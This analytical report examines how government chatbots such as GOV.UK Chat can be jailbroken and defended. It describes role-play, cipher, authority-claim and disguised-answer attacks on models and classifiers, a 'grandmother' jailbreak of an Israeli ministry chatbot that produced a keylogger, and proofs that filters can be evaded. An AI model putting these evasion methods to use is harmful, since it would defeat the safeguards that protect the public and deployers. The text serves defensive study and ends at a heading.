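The shares add up to more than 100% because most conversations used several techniques. "Data poisoning" here means tampering with the conversation, though the term often refers to tampering with a model's training data. In another 110 conversations, the students simply asked without using any technique, and 6.4% of those succeeded. A further 51 relied mainly on strings that software had found in earlier research, and these conversations had the highest success rate, 23.5%.

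Several families of jailbreak match the causes of failure above. Goal conflict exploits competing objectives, and encoding exploits mismatched generalisation. Claims of authority exploit the single stream of text, in which a user's claim to be an administrator arrives in the same form as the real administrator's instructions. Gradual escalation needs a chatbot that remembers earlier messages, as GOV.UK Chat does.

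The success rates are weak evidence of which family of techniques is most dangerous. The gap between data poisoning and encoding is based on 34 and 13 successes respectively, many of those conversations also used other techniques, and the students chose which techniques to try on each task. The overall rate describes what students achieved in two hours against a small model, so it can't be used to estimate the rate against Claude, and the robustness of current models needs to be tested separately.

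The differences between tasks may matter more to a public body. The students had nine tasks, including getting the model to show bias, give dangerous information and reveal a hidden word. Breaking an arbitrary restriction set in the system prompt had a success rate of 48%, far above the average. Most of GDS's limits on what GOV.UK Chat can write, such as its bans on poems and political opinions, are restrictions of this kind.

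### Whether any model is immune

In its 2024 post on jailbreaking, the Government Digital Service wrote that "No LLM model is immune to this risk". Every model that these researchers attacked was vulnerable to at least one attack, which supports the claim but doesn't prove it, since a future model might resist them all. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) offer a proof of a related claim in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*.

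They assume that every sentence has a score for some behaviour, such as politeness, from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good. They then describe the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved component before anyone has typed a prompt. The theorem has three premises:

- α is greater than zero, however small.
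- The ill-behaved component stays bad. Its average score is never above some negative number γ, whatever the prompt.
- The components remain distinguishable. In text drawn from P₋, each new sentence carries on average more than a fixed amount of evidence, β, that it came from P₋ and not from P₊.

If these hold, then for any small margin ε there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε. The prompt needs at most this many sentences:

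(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The proof works because a model adapts to its context. Each sentence typical of the ill-behaved component multiplies that component's weight relative to the other by roughly e^β, so even a tiny starting weight soon becomes dominant. If α is about two in a billion and β is 5, both within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models, and ε is 0.1, the formula gives about five sentences. Making α a thousand times smaller adds fewer than two more. In this theoretical model, refusal training that makes bad behaviour rarer without eliminating it therefore adds little protection.

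A system prompt offers only limited protection. Wolf and colleagues prove, under some additional assumptions, that the attack length sufficient to overcome a system prompt grows in proportion to the prompt's length. In their experiment with Llama 2, a system prompt delayed the model's change in behaviour by about one sentence.

The paper's summary presents the result as covering any behaviour that a model has some probability of showing, but the theorem applies only if the model contains a whole component that stays bad under every prompt. A model with a one-in-a-billion chance of writing an abusive sentence doesn't necessarily contain such a component. Wolf and colleagues found some evidence of a division into good and bad components in the way Llama models represent good and bad statements, but they left open how far real models divide this way.

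When its premises hold, the theorem guarantees that an attack prompt within a certain length exists, but even a short prompt can take a very long time to find. The proof builds the prompt by drawing sentences from the model's ill-behaved component, which no attacker can access directly. In the experiments, the researchers substituted a copy of Llama 2 that they had trained to behave badly. They could do this because Llama's weights are public, whereas someone attacking Claude through a government app has no copy to train.

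The result also concerns only the score of the next sentence. One rude sentence would be enough to embarrass a government department, but usable instructions for a weapon have to be long and correct, and Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that longer outputs would need a different scoring function. Their experiments measured traits such as agreeableness, which are very different from giving weapons instructions. The theorem also assumes that the model runs unaltered, so it doesn't cover methods that intervene while the model is writing, such as the one in *Any-Depth Alignment*. A limit on question length could rule out some of the prompts that the theorem guarantees exist.

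*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the best result that any alignment method could achieve with a given base model and a given measure of good answers. This limit helps show whether current training could be better, but it doesn't measure the effort needed to break a particular model.

The theorem covers only a model on its own, which is its largest gap for a public body. An attack on GOV.UK Chat also has to get past the input and output guardrails, and Wolf and colleagues prove nothing about whether a single prompt can defeat the model and both sets of guardrails.

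The theorem closest to covering output guardrails is about a system that generates several answers and releases the one with the best score. The attack length guaranteed to work against that system grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers. But the system always releases an answer, even if all of them are bad, whereas an output guardrail can withhold the draft. The guardrails are LLMs too and may have weaknesses, but a prompt that defeats the model writing the answer won't necessarily defeat the model checking it.

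## Why an application inherits the weaknesses of its model

With a deployer's instructions, documents and checks around it, a chatbot might seem much harder to misuse than the model alone. A simple argument suggests that many of the model's weaknesses carry over:

1. The deployer builds the service on a general-purpose model.
2. That model keeps abilities the service doesn't need, such as writing poems, computer code or political speeches.
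3. The system prompt and the retrieved passages steer the model towards the service's task without removing any of those abilities.
4. An input that overcomes the steering therefore gives the user access to a general-purpose model.

The Government Digital Service (GDS) uses Claude in GOV.UK Chat with no further training of its own. A user who gets past GDS's steering still faces Claude's refusal training and any guardrails.

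### Designs without a general-purpose model

Instead of using a general-purpose model, a public body could have staff write a fixed set of answers and let software choose among them. No input could then produce text that staff hadn't approved, but the service could answer only the questions they had anticipated.

A search tool that only quotes official pages would be equally safe, and it might lose less usefulness than one would expect. In GDS's early research, users found GOV.UK Chat faster and easier than browsing the site, but only comparable to using its search engine. The chatbot's advantage was combining information from several pages. With a search tool, someone who starts a business while receiving benefits would have to combine the information themselves.

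A third option is a small model trained only on text about the service's subject. It can't explain how to commit tax fraud if it has learned only about health. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, found that such a model answers questions much less well than a general one, so they used it as a check instead. In their method, a general model L writes an answer y to a prompt x. A small "guide" model G, trained only on the permitted subject, then calculates how probable the same text is. The system releases the answer only if

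log₂ [L(y|x) / G(y)] ≤ kN

where N is the answer's length in tokens and k is a threshold that the deployer sets. An off-topic answer is probable under L but very improbable under G, so the ratio is large and the system discards the answer. It makes up to T attempts before declining to answer.

This rule gives a mathematical guarantee. The system can release y only when L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), and T attempts multiply the chance by at most T. For every possible prompt, therefore,

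P(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y)

The right-hand side doesn't contain x. The guide never reads the user's message, so no wording can raise the limit.

Emde and colleagues tested the method on medical questions, using Llama-3-8B as the general model. Without restrictions, the model scored 73.4% on a standard set of questions about biomedical research. They set the threshold so that no prompt could produce any particular off-topic answer in their test set with a probability above one in 100,000. The score fell to 66.7%, counting only correct answers that the system would have released. With a limit of one in ten billion, the score fell to 47.7%.

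The guarantee is weaker than these probabilities suggest, because it applies to each exact answer separately. An attacker who wants a poison recipe would accept many different wordings, and their combined probability could be far higher. The guide also captures little of a text's meaning. A false promise of a tax refund uses ordinary tax vocabulary, so a guide trained on GOV.UK pages would probably let it through.

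### The Israeli Ministry of Labor's chatbot

In 2024, Israel's Ministry of Labor had a new chatbot on its website for questions about workers' rights. One sample question was whether an employer may dismiss someone who has to report for reserve duty. Researchers at CyberArk, a security company, tried to get the chatbot to do other things. *Operation Grandma* (Shimony and Dvash, 2024), published on 5 June, reports the results.

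Shimony and Dvash first asked the chatbot how to encrypt files using Python, a programming language. It replied that the service was available only between 17:00 and 09:00. They took this as a sign that the model had some safety training, though it could equally have been a stock reply to anything unexpected. They then started a word game with the chatbot and asked it to repeat its input. It produced passages of law and a file path that seemed to lead to a PDF. It returned the same text several times, which suggests that the application was supplying that text to the model.

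Finally, they had the chatbot role-play as their grandmother telling a bedtime story. It gave them Python code for encrypting files and then a basic keylogger, a program that records everything someone types, though they thought the code was poor.

*Israeli researchers convinced government AI to teach them*, Shahaf's article on the Israeli news site Ynet, reports that the chatbot also explained how to build a bomb and write ransomware and viruses. It quotes Gal Zror, the head of CyberArk's innovation lab, describing a version of the grandmother story about bombs. Shimony and Dvash show no bomb instructions from the ministry's chatbot, and they mention weapon design only as something that chatbots in general would help with. The evidence for the malware code is therefore much better than the evidence for the bomb instructions. In CyberArk's October 2024 podcast *Jailbreaking AI*, the company's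 head of research said that the attack had exposed the code running the chatbot, but the June report shows only the legal text and the file path.

Shimony and Dvash couldn't determine which model the ministry was using. Shahaf reports that the grandmother method no longer works on the ministry's chatbot but quotes nobody from the ministry, so it is unclear who blocked the method or how.

The code did little to help a criminal, since programming manuals explain how to encrypt files. The case matters more for showing that an employment law chatbot could write Python. Nobody would add that ability to such a service on purpose, so it almost certainly came with a general-purpose model.

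It is harder to show that the weakness to role-play also came from the model. That would require trying the same trick on the model without the ministry's application, which nobody could do without knowing which model it was. Shimony and Dvash found that a stronger version of the trick worked on ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. They reported that Gemini, Llama 3 and Mixtral were also vulnerable, while Claude resisted. Since the weakness was common among models at the time, the application probably inherited it.

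### How well a system prompt keeps a model to its task

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured how well steering works. They used system prompts to turn each model into 21 chatbots, including a bank's assistant and a scheduler for medical appointments. Each prompt listed what the chatbot should and shouldn't do and gave it rules for resisting prompt injection.

The off-topic questions came from a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They were harmless, so refusal training did not teach the models to decline them, and only the system prompt restricted them. The researchers asked each question plainly, then had another model rewrite it to look like a normal question for that chatbot. The table shows some of the results in English.

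| Model | On-topic questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

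Steering can work well, as it did with Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the disguises were a fairly mild test, because the model that wrote them didn't revise them after a refusal, as a persistent attacker would. With further rewording, Lei and colleagues got both Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT-5 to answer a programming question outside the chatbot's task.

One successful attempt can also make the next one easier. Lei and colleagues tested this on a chatbot for human resources, starting with a disguised question that the model had already accepted. After answering it, Llama-3.3 refused 2.8% of other disguised questions, down from 68.9%, and 53.0% of plain off-topic questions, down from 99.6%. Mistral's 24B model still refused nearly all the plain questions, but it refused 29.2% of the disguised ones, down from 92.9%. GOV.UK Chat may be exposed to the same effect, since it gives the model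 the user's earlier messages as context.

Better prompting helps some models much more than others. When the researchers added a reminder after the user's message, telling the model to return to its system prompt, Llama-3.3 refused 85.4% of disguised questions, up from 4.2%, and still accepted 98.3% of on-topic questions. But the reminder did not remove the model's knowledge of the exam subjects, and it still answered about one disguised question in seven.

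### Whether retrieved documents make a model safer

Retrieval can help keep a model on task by supplying trustworthy text, usually with an instruction to use nothing else, but models don't always obey that instruction. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), a Bloomberg study, tested this by asking models harmless factual questions and supplying five irrelevant paragraphs from Wikipedia. A model that relied only on the paragraphs should have got every question wrong, but Phi-3 Medium got 28.8% right, GPT-4o 2.9% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.9%. GDS gives its model a similar instruction to ignore its training, and these results suggest that a good model will usually, but not always, comply.

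In their main experiment, An and colleagues asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions without using any jailbreaking technique. They asked each question once with no documents and once with the five Wikipedia paragraphs that a keyword search ranked highest. They then evaluated the answers with Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe.

With retrieval, eight of the eleven models gave many more unsafe answers. Llama-3-8B's rate rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. The documents were rarely the source of the unsafe content, since 94.7% of the retrieved sets contained no harmful answer to the question. The table groups the unsafe answers by the type of documents the model received.

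| Model | Unsafe answers, no documents | Unsafe answers, safe documents | Unsafe answers, at least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B (v0.3) | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Models produced unsafe answers from safe documents in two main ways. Sometimes they put harmless information to harmful use, for example by turning a passage about police tracking cars by GPS into advice on using GPS to escape the police. At other times they added dangerous details from their own training, though they were told to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that refusal training, which mostly uses questions without documents, doesn't carry over well to requests to summarise sources.

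Gemma-7B's low figures are misleading. The model seemed safe when given documents largely because it was bad at using them. It correctly answered only 42.5% of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, and refused to answer 22.2%.

A later study, *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), found that the content of the documents matters more than the Bloomberg results suggest. It chose the documents directly instead of leaving the choice to a search engine, and put 346 harmful questions to five small open models under four conditions: no documents, documents including one with the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and unrelated documents.

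Every model became much more dangerous when the documents contained the answer. Llama-3.1-8B went from correctly answering 6.4% of the harmful questions without documents to 41.3% with them, and Qwen-2.5-7B went from 15.9% to 82.9%. When the documents were on topic but lacked the answer, the rate of harmful responses was about the same as without documents, or lower, for three models, slightly higher for Phi-4, and clearly higher for Qwen. All five models were safest with unrelated documents, partly because they often replied that the documents didn't cover the question.

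The two studies used different models and defined safe documents differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. An and colleagues relied on two LLMs to decide whether documents were safe, so some documents classed as safe may have contained details that helped with a harmful answer. Judgments of the answers are also uncertain. When Indira Saravanan and Fraser compared three automated safety judges, some pairs agreed only moderately.

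GOV.UK is unlikely to contain instructions for making a weapon. A question about weapons would probably retrieve mostly irrelevant pages, and the model might well reply that it has no relevant guidance. Questions about evading official rules are a more realistic concern, because a page explaining what tax inspectors check could also help someone avoid being caught. A model that declines because it lacks a relevant page hasn't necessarily identified the request as dangerous. If an attacker persuades it to use what it learned in training, the lack of a page no longer prevents it from answering.

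Retrieval disrupts some jailbreaks. An and colleagues used software to find strings of text that made Llama-3-8B answer harmful questions when it had no documents to draw on. Most of these strings failed once the model received documents. Strings optimised with documents present worked better, but adding a string to the question changed which documents the search returned, which made the attack less reliable. The software needed full access to the model's internals, so the experiment gives little indication of how retrieval affects a role-play that someone types into a government app.

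Neither study added guardrails, so their rates describe models with retrieval and not complete services.

### Protection concentrated on the gravest harms

A user who gets past the deployer's steering still faces the developer's protections, which vary greatly by subject. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, times how long its team needs to find a universal jailbreak, meaning a reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a category. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, reports that for one model this took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm.

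Davies attributes the difference to companies deliberately investing in protection against a narrow set of requests. He acknowledges that the time taken is a rough measure, and it reflects specialists who do this every day. But a thirtyfold gap is too large for imprecise timing to explain.

This ordering makes sense for a developer, because helping someone make a biological weapon could be catastrophic. It helps much less with a deployer's own restrictions, which can cover answers the developer has no reason to prevent. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that should only explain how to use a clinical research platform. If it gives a user a diagnosis, it could breach professional or regulatory rules even if the diagnosis is correct.

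Some of the developer's protection may also be outside the model, in separate classifiers that monitor conversations for harmful content. Davies names these among the investments that have made models harder to break. A deployer that runs the model on another company's cloud needs to find out whether the classifiers are included. GDS's transparency record describes only the checks in GDS's own application.

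### When the developer replaces the model

Replacing a model can make an application much more robust. Davies compared two models released six months apart. His team broke the first in about ten minutes with a publicly known attack and needed more than seven hours to break the second. The Government Digital Service says it constantly monitors for model changes that might affect GOV.UK Chat's performance.

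More capable models aren't automatically more robust against jailbreaking. In data from a public jailbreaking competition, a model's score on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. A newer model doesn't necessarily enforce the deployer's own restrictions better, either. In tests by Lei and colleagues, GPT-5 refused 63.4% of disguised off-topic questions, while the older and smaller GPT-4o mini refused 92.7%. GPT-4o mini also refused about a third of legitimate questions, so a deployer might still prefer GPT-5 despite its greater exposure to disguised requests.

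Smaller changes can have large effects in either direction. Lei and colleagues compared versions of Qwen-3 that reason before answering with versions that don't. With reasoning, the 32B model refused 3.9% of disguised questions, down from 17.5%, while the similarly sized 30B model refused 93.1%, up from 24.0%.

A developer's safety results for the bare model can't replace a test of the new application. Of the five models that Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested, Qwen-2.5-7B was the third safest without documents but the least safe with documents that contained the answer or covered the same topic.

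The deployer's prompts may also stop working as intended. The reminder that helped Llama-3.3 stay on task made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse far more off-topic questions, but it also cut the model's acceptance of legitimate ones from 96.7% to 56.6%. A public body that kept the same prompt when it changed models could end up with a chatbot that was harder to jailbreak but refused over 40% of legitimate questions.

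## Checks on questions and answers

A system prompt that works with one model can fail with another, so a deployer needs some protection that doesn't depend on the answering model following the system prompt. GOV.UK Chat relies on input and output guardrails for this.

### The guardrails in GOV.UK Chat

The input guardrail uses an LLM to pass or fail the user's question. According to *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, an input guardrail might look for jailbreak attempts or attempts to expose the underlying prompts.

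The output guardrail checks the draft answer against several rules at once. The LLM returns the numbers of any rules the draft breaks, and ordinary software converts them into the rules' names. A program can easily act on this fixed format, but it includes no explanation. When a result looks wrong, GDS's developers can run the same prompts by hand in Anthropic's testing tool and ask the model for its reasoning.

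GDS considered three designs for the output check in July 2024, according to *Output guardrails*. Separate LLM calls for each rule would have been easier to inspect and could have used different models, but would have been slower and more expensive. A model trained for the job was expected to be more accurate but needed a large set of examples. The team chose a single call to GPT-4o covering all the rules. This design did well in tests, used fewer resources and could be ready in time for the pilot, though the team recognised that such a complex prompt might fail. The chatbot has since moved to Claude, but the documentation, last updated in April 2026, still describes one check against a set of rules.

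The team was particularly concerned about false positives, which would make the chatbot less useful. It considered missed bad answers acceptable in a closed pilot, but that makes much less sense now that anyone with the app can use the service. By November 2024, when GDS (2024) wrote about jailbreaks in its internal testing, it had used earlier test results to improve the guardrails.

GDS publishes most of the chatbot's code but keeps the prompts private. They contain inflammatory examples of what the chatbot shouldn't write, and GDS learned from its jailbreak testing that seeing the prompts would give an attacker a significant advantage. Withholding them is sensible, but some of the protection then depends on secrecy.

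### What each check can miss

The input guardrail can stop an obvious trick before the system generates an answer, but it can't check what answer an innocent question will get. The café owner's question about how to pay a weekend helper is innocent, so only a check on the answer can catch advice to keep the wages off the books. The output guardrail also doesn't need to detect the attacker's method, because a limerick mocking the chancellor breaks the rule on political rhetoric however the user obtained it.

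Output checks have trouble when the meaning of an answer depends on the question. Anthropic found this with its own classifiers, which are models that label text as harmful or harmless. The system described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) had one classifier for inputs and one for outputs. The output classifier stopped many common jailbreaks, and the input classifier could block attempts to get around it.

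Attackers get past the two checks by making the question and the answer each look harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack. In one, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful request through a long, innocent text, such as computer code, and has the model reassemble them. In the other, the attacker has the model disguise its answer, for example by referring to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings, so someone who sees only the answer may find nothing wrong with it.

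Anthropic responded with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. Paid attackers found 2 serious failures in 226,000 attempts against it, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the separate classifiers. The failure rate therefore fell by about half. The new classifier cost about 50% more to run because a larger model now read the answers.

If GOV.UK Chat's output guardrail sees only the draft answer, as the documentation suggests, it has the same gap. The gap probably matters less for enforcing a public body's own rules than for blocking weapons instructions, because a political insult does little damage if nobody can recognise it, while instructions for a weapon are still useful in code words. The disguises also make the model worse at its task. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a difficult science test, but scored 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that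 combined scattered requests with disguised answers.

### When the checker is also an LLM

According to the Government Digital Service's (GDS) October 2025 record, the same Claude model writes and checks the answers, so the checker can read whatever the writer can. But if a role-play works because of a gap in Claude's training, the checker has the same gap. The checker also receives the attacker's words in the same text as GDS's rules, so a question can include instructions meant for the checker. To attack the output guardrail this way, the attacker would first have to get the answering model to include those instructions in its draft.

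The checker has an easier task because it only has to classify text, not weigh a helpful answer against a refusal. A prompt that misleads Claude as a writer won't necessarily mislead it as a checker, and a deployer has to measure how often both fail on the same prompt.

Cunningham and colleagues compared two LLM classifiers of different sizes with a probe, a simple calculation on the internal state of the model that is writing the answer. They used about 7,000 conversations in which people had tried to get harmful information. The two LLMs agreed with each other more closely than the probe agreed with the larger LLM. Combining the two LLMs helped modestly, and combining the larger one with the probe helped much more.

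All three had learned from similar training data, so the benefit probably came from the probe using a different kind of information. This suggests that a second LLM reading the same text adds less protection than its test score would imply. A deployer can't easily copy Anthropic's solution, because a customer of a hosted model normally receives only the text the model writes.

### The arithmetic of layers

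Suppose an attack has to get past an input guardrail, the model's refusal training and an output guardrail, and each of these layers misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share of attacks that gets through is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

In general, the calculation has to use the chance that each layer misses an attack that the earlier layers have already missed:

P(all miss) = P(1 misses) × P(2 misses | 1 missed) × P(3 misses | 1 and 2 missed)

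If every attack that passes the first layer also passes the second, the middle factor is 1 and the result is 0.1 × 1 × 0.1, or 1%. Ten times as many attacks then succeed, even though each layer still misses 10% when tested alone. If all three layers miss the same attacks, 10% succeed and two of the layers add no protection.

Checking answers with the same classifier that checked the prompts can add little protection. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 34% of 1,097 jailbreak prompts passed Llama Guard 2, Meta's safety classifier. The prompts that passed were given to three models that would answer harmful questions, and between 59% and 67% of the answers passed Llama Guard as well. Some of those answers may have been harmless, and so correctly passed.

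Attackers can also try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, 1,000 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. At 1% per attempt, 100 attempts would give the same chance. Real attackers may do better, since they can learn from each refusal. Published defences have mostly failed against attackers who adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke 12 defences, most of them with success rates above 90%.

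### A simulated defence for government chatbots

*CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes a seven-layer defence specifically for government chatbots and tests four of the layers in a simulation. One looks for known attack phrases, one compares the meaning of messages, one keeps a running risk score for the conversation, and one looks for unusual patterns across it. The simulation leaves out access controls, cross-checking by several models and human review.

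The layer that compares meanings does most of the checking. It converts each message into a vector, much as GOV.UK Chat's search does, and measures its similarity to the average of 15 sentences about hacking and other attacks. It also compares the message with 15 sentences about government services. The layer flags a message that is much closer to the attack sentences, and it can also flag a conversation that drifts towards them.

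The four layers detected 72.9% of 716 attacks but wrongly flagged 13.8% of 720 harmless cases. On a service where attacks are rare, false positives at that rate would far outnumber real detections. Patil therefore added graded responses. If only the meaning layer flags a message, the system still answers it, with extra monitoring, and blocks it only if there is further evidence. This cut false positives to 2.9%, but the system then blocked only 29.3% of attacks. It flagged another 43.6% without blocking them, leaving them to layers that the simulation didn't include.

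The 2.9% figure is also less reassuring than it looks. Patil's breakdown shows that all the remaining false positives came from 150 harmless multi-message conversations about government services. These were the part of the test most like real use of a government chatbot, and the system blocked 14% of them, the same share as before graded responses were added. The improvement came entirely from 570 single messages, most of them from general-purpose safety tests. Patil had put security-related messages in 40% of the conversations to make the test harder, so the rate in ordinary use might be lower.

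Detection depended heavily on the subject. On JailbreakBench, a public collection of harmful requests, the system detected 47% of requests overall. It caught all ten about malware and hacking, but four of ten about disinformation, four of ten about fraud, and two of ten about harassment and discrimination. The attack sentences were about hacking, so a request for a sexist email about a colleague doesn't resemble them. A public body worried about abuse or false political claims would need different attack sentences.

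Patil wrote some of the test attacks, and the system did better on these. It detected 70% of the requests Patil wrote in the style of JailbreakBench, compared with 47% of the real JailbreakBench requests. It also detected all 70 attacks that escalated or changed subject gradually over many messages, but Patil had scripted those too. The result shows that tracking a whole conversation can expose an attack that looks harmless one message at a time, but not that the system would catch someone trying to avoid detection.

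The main simulation had no LLM answering the questions, so it measured detection, not harmful output. In a follow-up, Patil gave 30 of the undetected requests to TinyLlama, a very small model with little safety training, which complied with 26. Claude would probably refuse more of them.

Patil also estimates how well several layers might work together. The estimated chances of a gradually escalating attack getting past four of the layers, one of them human review, are 30%, 15%, 20% and 5%, which multiply to 0.045%. To allow for shared weaknesses, Patil uses the formula

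P = P(independent)^(1−ρ) × P(weakest layer)^ρ

where ρ runs from 0 for independent failures to 1 for complete overlap. For ρ = 0.7, Patil reports 8.2%, although the formula with these inputs gives about 4.3%. Either figure is roughly a hundred times the independent estimate or more. All the inputs are guesses informed by other research, so the calculation shows how much depends on the overlap without showing how large it is.

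### Developers' own classifiers

Anthropic got much stronger results on a narrower task. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in tests. They increased computing costs by 23.7% and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

The version that Anthropic published in January 2026 begins with a probe, which adds almost no computation because it reuses calculations the model has already made. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and the system combines the two scores. The table compares this system with earlier designs, which Cunningham and colleagues tested in the same general way. A serious failure is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons, with each answer at least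 half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| Design | Attempts | Serious failures | Failures per 100,000 attempts | Real queries refused | Relative running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
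| Probe, then classifier and probe together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a method that worked on all eight questions. One serious failure in 198,000 attempts is an impressive result. The last three designs had too few failures between them to rank them reliably from the table, but the drop in computation is much clearer.

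Paid attackers who tested the design that uses both a small and a larger classifier also found no method that got detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. One group's failure to find a universal jailbreak is therefore limited evidence about what a more skilled group could do.

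These classifiers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their results don't measure how often GOV.UK Chat's guardrails miss political rhetoric or unsuitable advice. A public body could adapt the method, which generates training examples from written rules about what is allowed, but it would have to train and maintain its own classifier, which GDS decided against in 2024.

### A theoretical limit on filters

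Anthropic's results leave open whether a good enough filter could stop every attack. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, no input filter that uses little compute can stop every attack. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. One version requires squaring a number repeatedly, and because each step needs the result of the last, using more computers doesn't speed it up.

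The attack in the proof works as follows:

1. The attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle that looks like a string of random digits.
2. The attacker has a text generator write an innocent question. Such generators use random numbers to choose between likely words, and the attacker supplies the puzzle's digits instead.
3. The target model works out the digits from the wording of the question, solves the puzzle and follows the hidden request.
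4. A much faster filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle. Without solving it, the filter can't distinguish the digits from random ones, or the question from an innocent one.

A filter that lets innocent questions through must therefore let this one through too. The result depends on several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist. This is a standard assumption in cryptography, but nobody has proved it.
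- The filter runs significantly faster than the model.
- The filter can't see the model's internal workings while it is in use.
- Innocent questions vary enough to hide a puzzle in their wording.
- The model is one that recognises such puzzles, solves them and obeys what it finds.

The last assumption is the most restrictive. The theorem establishes that such a model exists, but Ball and colleagues concede in the 2025 version that its behaviour may be contrived. The proof does not show that Claude would decode a puzzle from the wording of a question about tax. The theorem supports the conclusion that no external filter that uses little compute can be safe for every possible model. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the result as applying to any filter-based system, which is broader than the theorem supports.

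Simpler attacks exploit the same difference in computing power. When Ball and colleagues disguised their jailbreak prompts with a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet, the share that passed Llama Guard rose from 34% to 88%, and the share that passed ShieldGemma, a small Google classifier, rose from 79% to 92%. According to Quanta Magazine, other researchers used a substitution cipher to get forbidden answers from Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

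A government chatbot has some advantage against attacks like these, because it can reject text in cipher without turning away many genuine users. Rejecting cipher wouldn't help against the attack in the proof, where the question reads normally.

GDS uses the same model for the guardrail and the answer, but the guardrail may still do much less computation because it returns only a pass or a fail, which is far less text than an answer. Letting the guardrail reason for longer would reduce this difference but slow the service down. The theorem does not apply to Anthropic's probe because the probe reads the model's internal state.

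Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on output filters that holds even if the filter does more computation than the model, but only for harm that nobody can recognise quickly. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of customer. They acknowledge that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise, so the result has little bearing on a ban on insults or political rhetoric. It is more relevant to plausible advice that proves harmful only after someone follows it.

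### Speed and the display of answers

Guardrails also lengthen users' wait for an answer, which averaged 10.7 seconds in the pilots. The Government Digital Service found this acceptable, but satisfaction rose when it simulated faster answers. The newest models it had tried were more powerful but slower, and it put accuracy before speed.

Some checks cause more delay than others. An input guardrail could run while the system searches for relevant pages, since neither task needs the other's result. An output guardrail that judges the complete answer can't start until the model has finished writing. Making a separate call for each rule would cost more, and it would add delay unless the calls ran at the same time.

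A deployer can save time by running the more intensive checks only on suspicious cases, as Anthropic does with its second classifier. Patil proposes the same approach for cross-checking by several models, which would apply to 5–10% of questions. Even so, Patil estimates that the automated layers would roughly double the computing cost of each question.

Streaming, which shows an answer as the model writes it, did well in GDS's user tests, but GDS expects that redesigning the guardrails to support it would take substantial work. Users would see part of an answer before the guardrails could check all of it.

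Anthropic's classifiers assess an answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through, but the user may already have read the earlier part. In their comparison of probes and classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if a classifier flagged it at any point, and they note that this may understate how often attacks succeed.

A single sentence of political abuse on GOV.UK is enough for a damaging screenshot, whereas the first few lines of a weapon recipe may be useless without the rest. GDS could hold back each sentence until a guardrail had approved it. That would require more checks per answer, and each check would have to run before the rest of the answer was available.

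## Ordinary users and people who attack the chatbot

Guardrails check every question, and most come from people who only want an answer. In 2024, the Government Digital Service told these users that they were highly unlikely to see harmful output.

That reassurance depends on ordinary questions almost never leading to harmful text, and on attackers and ordinary users being different people. The evidence for the first assumption is mixed, and the second is mostly wrong.

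### The 508 attempts

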